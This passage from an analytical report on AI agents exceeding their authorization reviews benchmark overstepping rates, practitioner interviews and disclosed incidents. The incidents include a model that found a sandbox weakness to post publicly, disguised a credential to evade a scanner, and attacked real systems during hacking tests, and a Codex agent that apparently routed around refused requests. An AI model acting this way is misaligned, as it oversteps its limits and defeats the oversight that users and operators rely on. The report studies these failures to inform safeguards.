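In one task, the user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent posts a reply from the user's account that includes sensitive code, then reports the correct fix. It has completed the task and also done something listed in *O*.

The test environment does not block the actions in *O*, but the agent can always finish its task without them. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses any out-of-bounds proposal. Zhang and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs across 24 configurations.

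Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs that they completed, so completing the task did not indicate good conduct.

| Comparison | Share of runs in which the agent overstepped |
|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | 19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high effort |
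| Type of pressure | 17.6% with an injected instruction, 23.5% with an ordinary pressure |
| Effect of overstepping | 17.9% if directly harmful, 20.8% if not |
| Contact with the user | 14.0% if the agent asked before finishing, 21.6% if it did not |

The second row matters most for permission design. An ordinary pressure might be a vague request, a proper procedure that takes more steps than a shortcut, or a colleague without authority who says something is urgent. Defences such as CaMeL and Fides separate trusted text from untrusted text, but this separation doesn't help when the manager's own vague request leads the assistant to do too much, because that request is trusted.

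The difference in the third row could be due to chance. If models held back mainly to avoid harm, as the reasons in Kanchi's study suggest, harmful actions should have been clearly rarer. They were significantly rarer only for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from known failures and added pressure to each, so they go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. The benchmark could also miss some overstepping, since *O* lists only a few of the actions in *P* \ *D*.

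The last row also doesn't prove that asking makes agents safer. Agents that ask may be more careful in other ways, and the simulated user never approved an out-of-bounds action. But the real people who supervised an agent through a simulated day let at least 40% of its extra actions run. *DelegationBench* (2026) also objects that AuthorizationBench measures only overreach. An agent that asked about every step would get a perfect score without saving anyone any work.

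### Telling the agent where to stop

Stating the limits in the request seems to reduce out-of-scope actions. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested coding agents on harmless tasks with and without a statement of what the user had authorized. In Claude Code, removing the statement raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. Other combinations showed similar increases.

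Qu and colleagues conclude that the agents were matching the declared text instead of working out the limits from the task. The practical advice for users is still to state the limits, but they can only rule out actions they think of. Few managers would think to add that a question about a reminder is not a request to pay.

*SNARE* (2026) reports that agents overstepped on 19.51% of harmless coding tasks, close to the figure from AuthorizationBench. This agreement is weak evidence of how often agents overstep in normal use, because both benchmarks used only scenarios that had passed checks that they could trigger overstepping.

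The effect of the harness is uncertain. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the overeager-agent study found much lower rates in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, than in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In AuthorizationBench, average rates for three harnesses, including OpenHands, differed by less than two percentage points.

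### What software practitioners experience

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and then surveyed 115. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. Another found that an agent with full permission had created extra files and edited the project's introductory document.

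A third interviewee used Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several of its requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee thought it had found a way around the refusals, but could not tell whether the new route respected them.

These are individual recollections, and the survey does not show how common such experiences are, because the researchers dropped the question about unexpected behaviour after trying it out. However, 67.3% of respondents said they were less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task. They can judge this only when the agent asks for approval, and an agent does not need to ask before overstepping inside a folder it may already edit. In addition, 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

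Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users refuse an approach as well as an action. If a user refuses only the action of reading a password file, the agent can still get the password elsewhere. Refusing the approach would forbid anything that requires the password. A guard can enforce the first kind of refusal by blocking one call, but to enforce the second, someone has to find every route to the password or protect the password itself.

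### Two disclosures from July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described problems with an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the benchmark's public instructions, which told participants to submit results on GitHub. A sandbox should have prevented this, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then posted publicly. In another case, after a scanner blocked an attempt to use an access credential, the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner.

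The failed assumption was that an agent will stop when the system refuses it. OpenAI says earlier models usually did stop at such limits and return to the user. That is partly why checks on single actions worked, since a guard that blocks nine attempts out of ten is adequate only if the agent gives up before one gets through.

Strictly speaking, the model exceeded its permissions, since nobody had granted it access to GitHub. But its authority included anything it could bring about by any means, including through the flaw in the sandbox, which earlier models in the same sandbox had failed to find. An agent's authority therefore depends on its skill as well as its permissions, and can grow when a firm installs a better model and changes nothing else.

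OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can halt it, then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be minor, but it did not publish how many were caught or missed.

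Ten days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests of their hacking ability. The prompts described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where the models could look. The test machines were connected to the internet by mistake, and the models found real systems and treated them as part of the exercise.

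Here the mistake was to assume that the environment would define the task. If an agent can reach only the test systems, nobody needs to say which systems are out of bounds. Without that barrier, the models could reach systems they were not supposed to attack, and nothing marked those systems as out of bounds. Anthropic thinks that a prompt with a clear scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. That fits the results of Qu and colleagues, but OpenAI's model did not follow a clear instruction about where to post.

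When the three Claude models saw signs that the systems were real, the oldest recognized that they were and continued. Another considered the possibility but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures and saw the newest model's behaviour as a possible sign of progress.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) revised this explanation and added a fourth incident. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic also reran the newest model from points in its original run. Most of the reruns continued the attack, so the model's original decision to stop may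 have been luck.

### Better models or enforced limits

The differences between models are the best evidence that training can help. With the same permissions and the same temptation, some models in Kanchi's study exceeded their task nine times in ten and others never did. In Anthropic's simulation of its most serious incident, the model from the original incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Restraint also works where no guard can, because an honest model does not misreport its incident's severity and can hold back from an action that no administrator thought to forbid.

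A firm cannot rely on a model to stay within its task, because the firm does not choose how its vendor trains the next version, and a change of harness can also alter the model's behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of AuthorizationBench runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. All 24 configurations overstepped in at least 10% of runs, and a rate of 30% for severely harmful actions is far too high for anything a firm cannot undo. More capable models may also find ways to overstep that weaker ones miss, so a model that oversteps less often could still need firmer limits.

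Kanchi concludes that enforcement has to sit below the model until models reliably respect assignments. The fixed guard supports this, because it worked equally well for a model that crossed in 27 of 40 episodes and one that crossed in three. But it needed a record that assigned every resource to one agent. Kanchi stresses that the guard enforces this record and does not change permissions, so its success does not contradict the claim that permissions cannot follow each task. Somebody still has to keep the record as current as the permissions would have to be, though, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. Keeping it current is realistic where a ticket already names the pipeline or incident an agent should work on, but a request to sort out Harlow Print's complaint includes nothing that a guard could look up.

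For payments, at least, the office should not rely on the model to stay within its task. A guard could block any payment to a supplier unless the manager had asked the assistant to pay that supplier. This would have stopped the 900-euro payment whichever model was running. The guard would not stop the assistant from answering the manager's question with a misleading account of the dispute, because the manager had asked it to answer.
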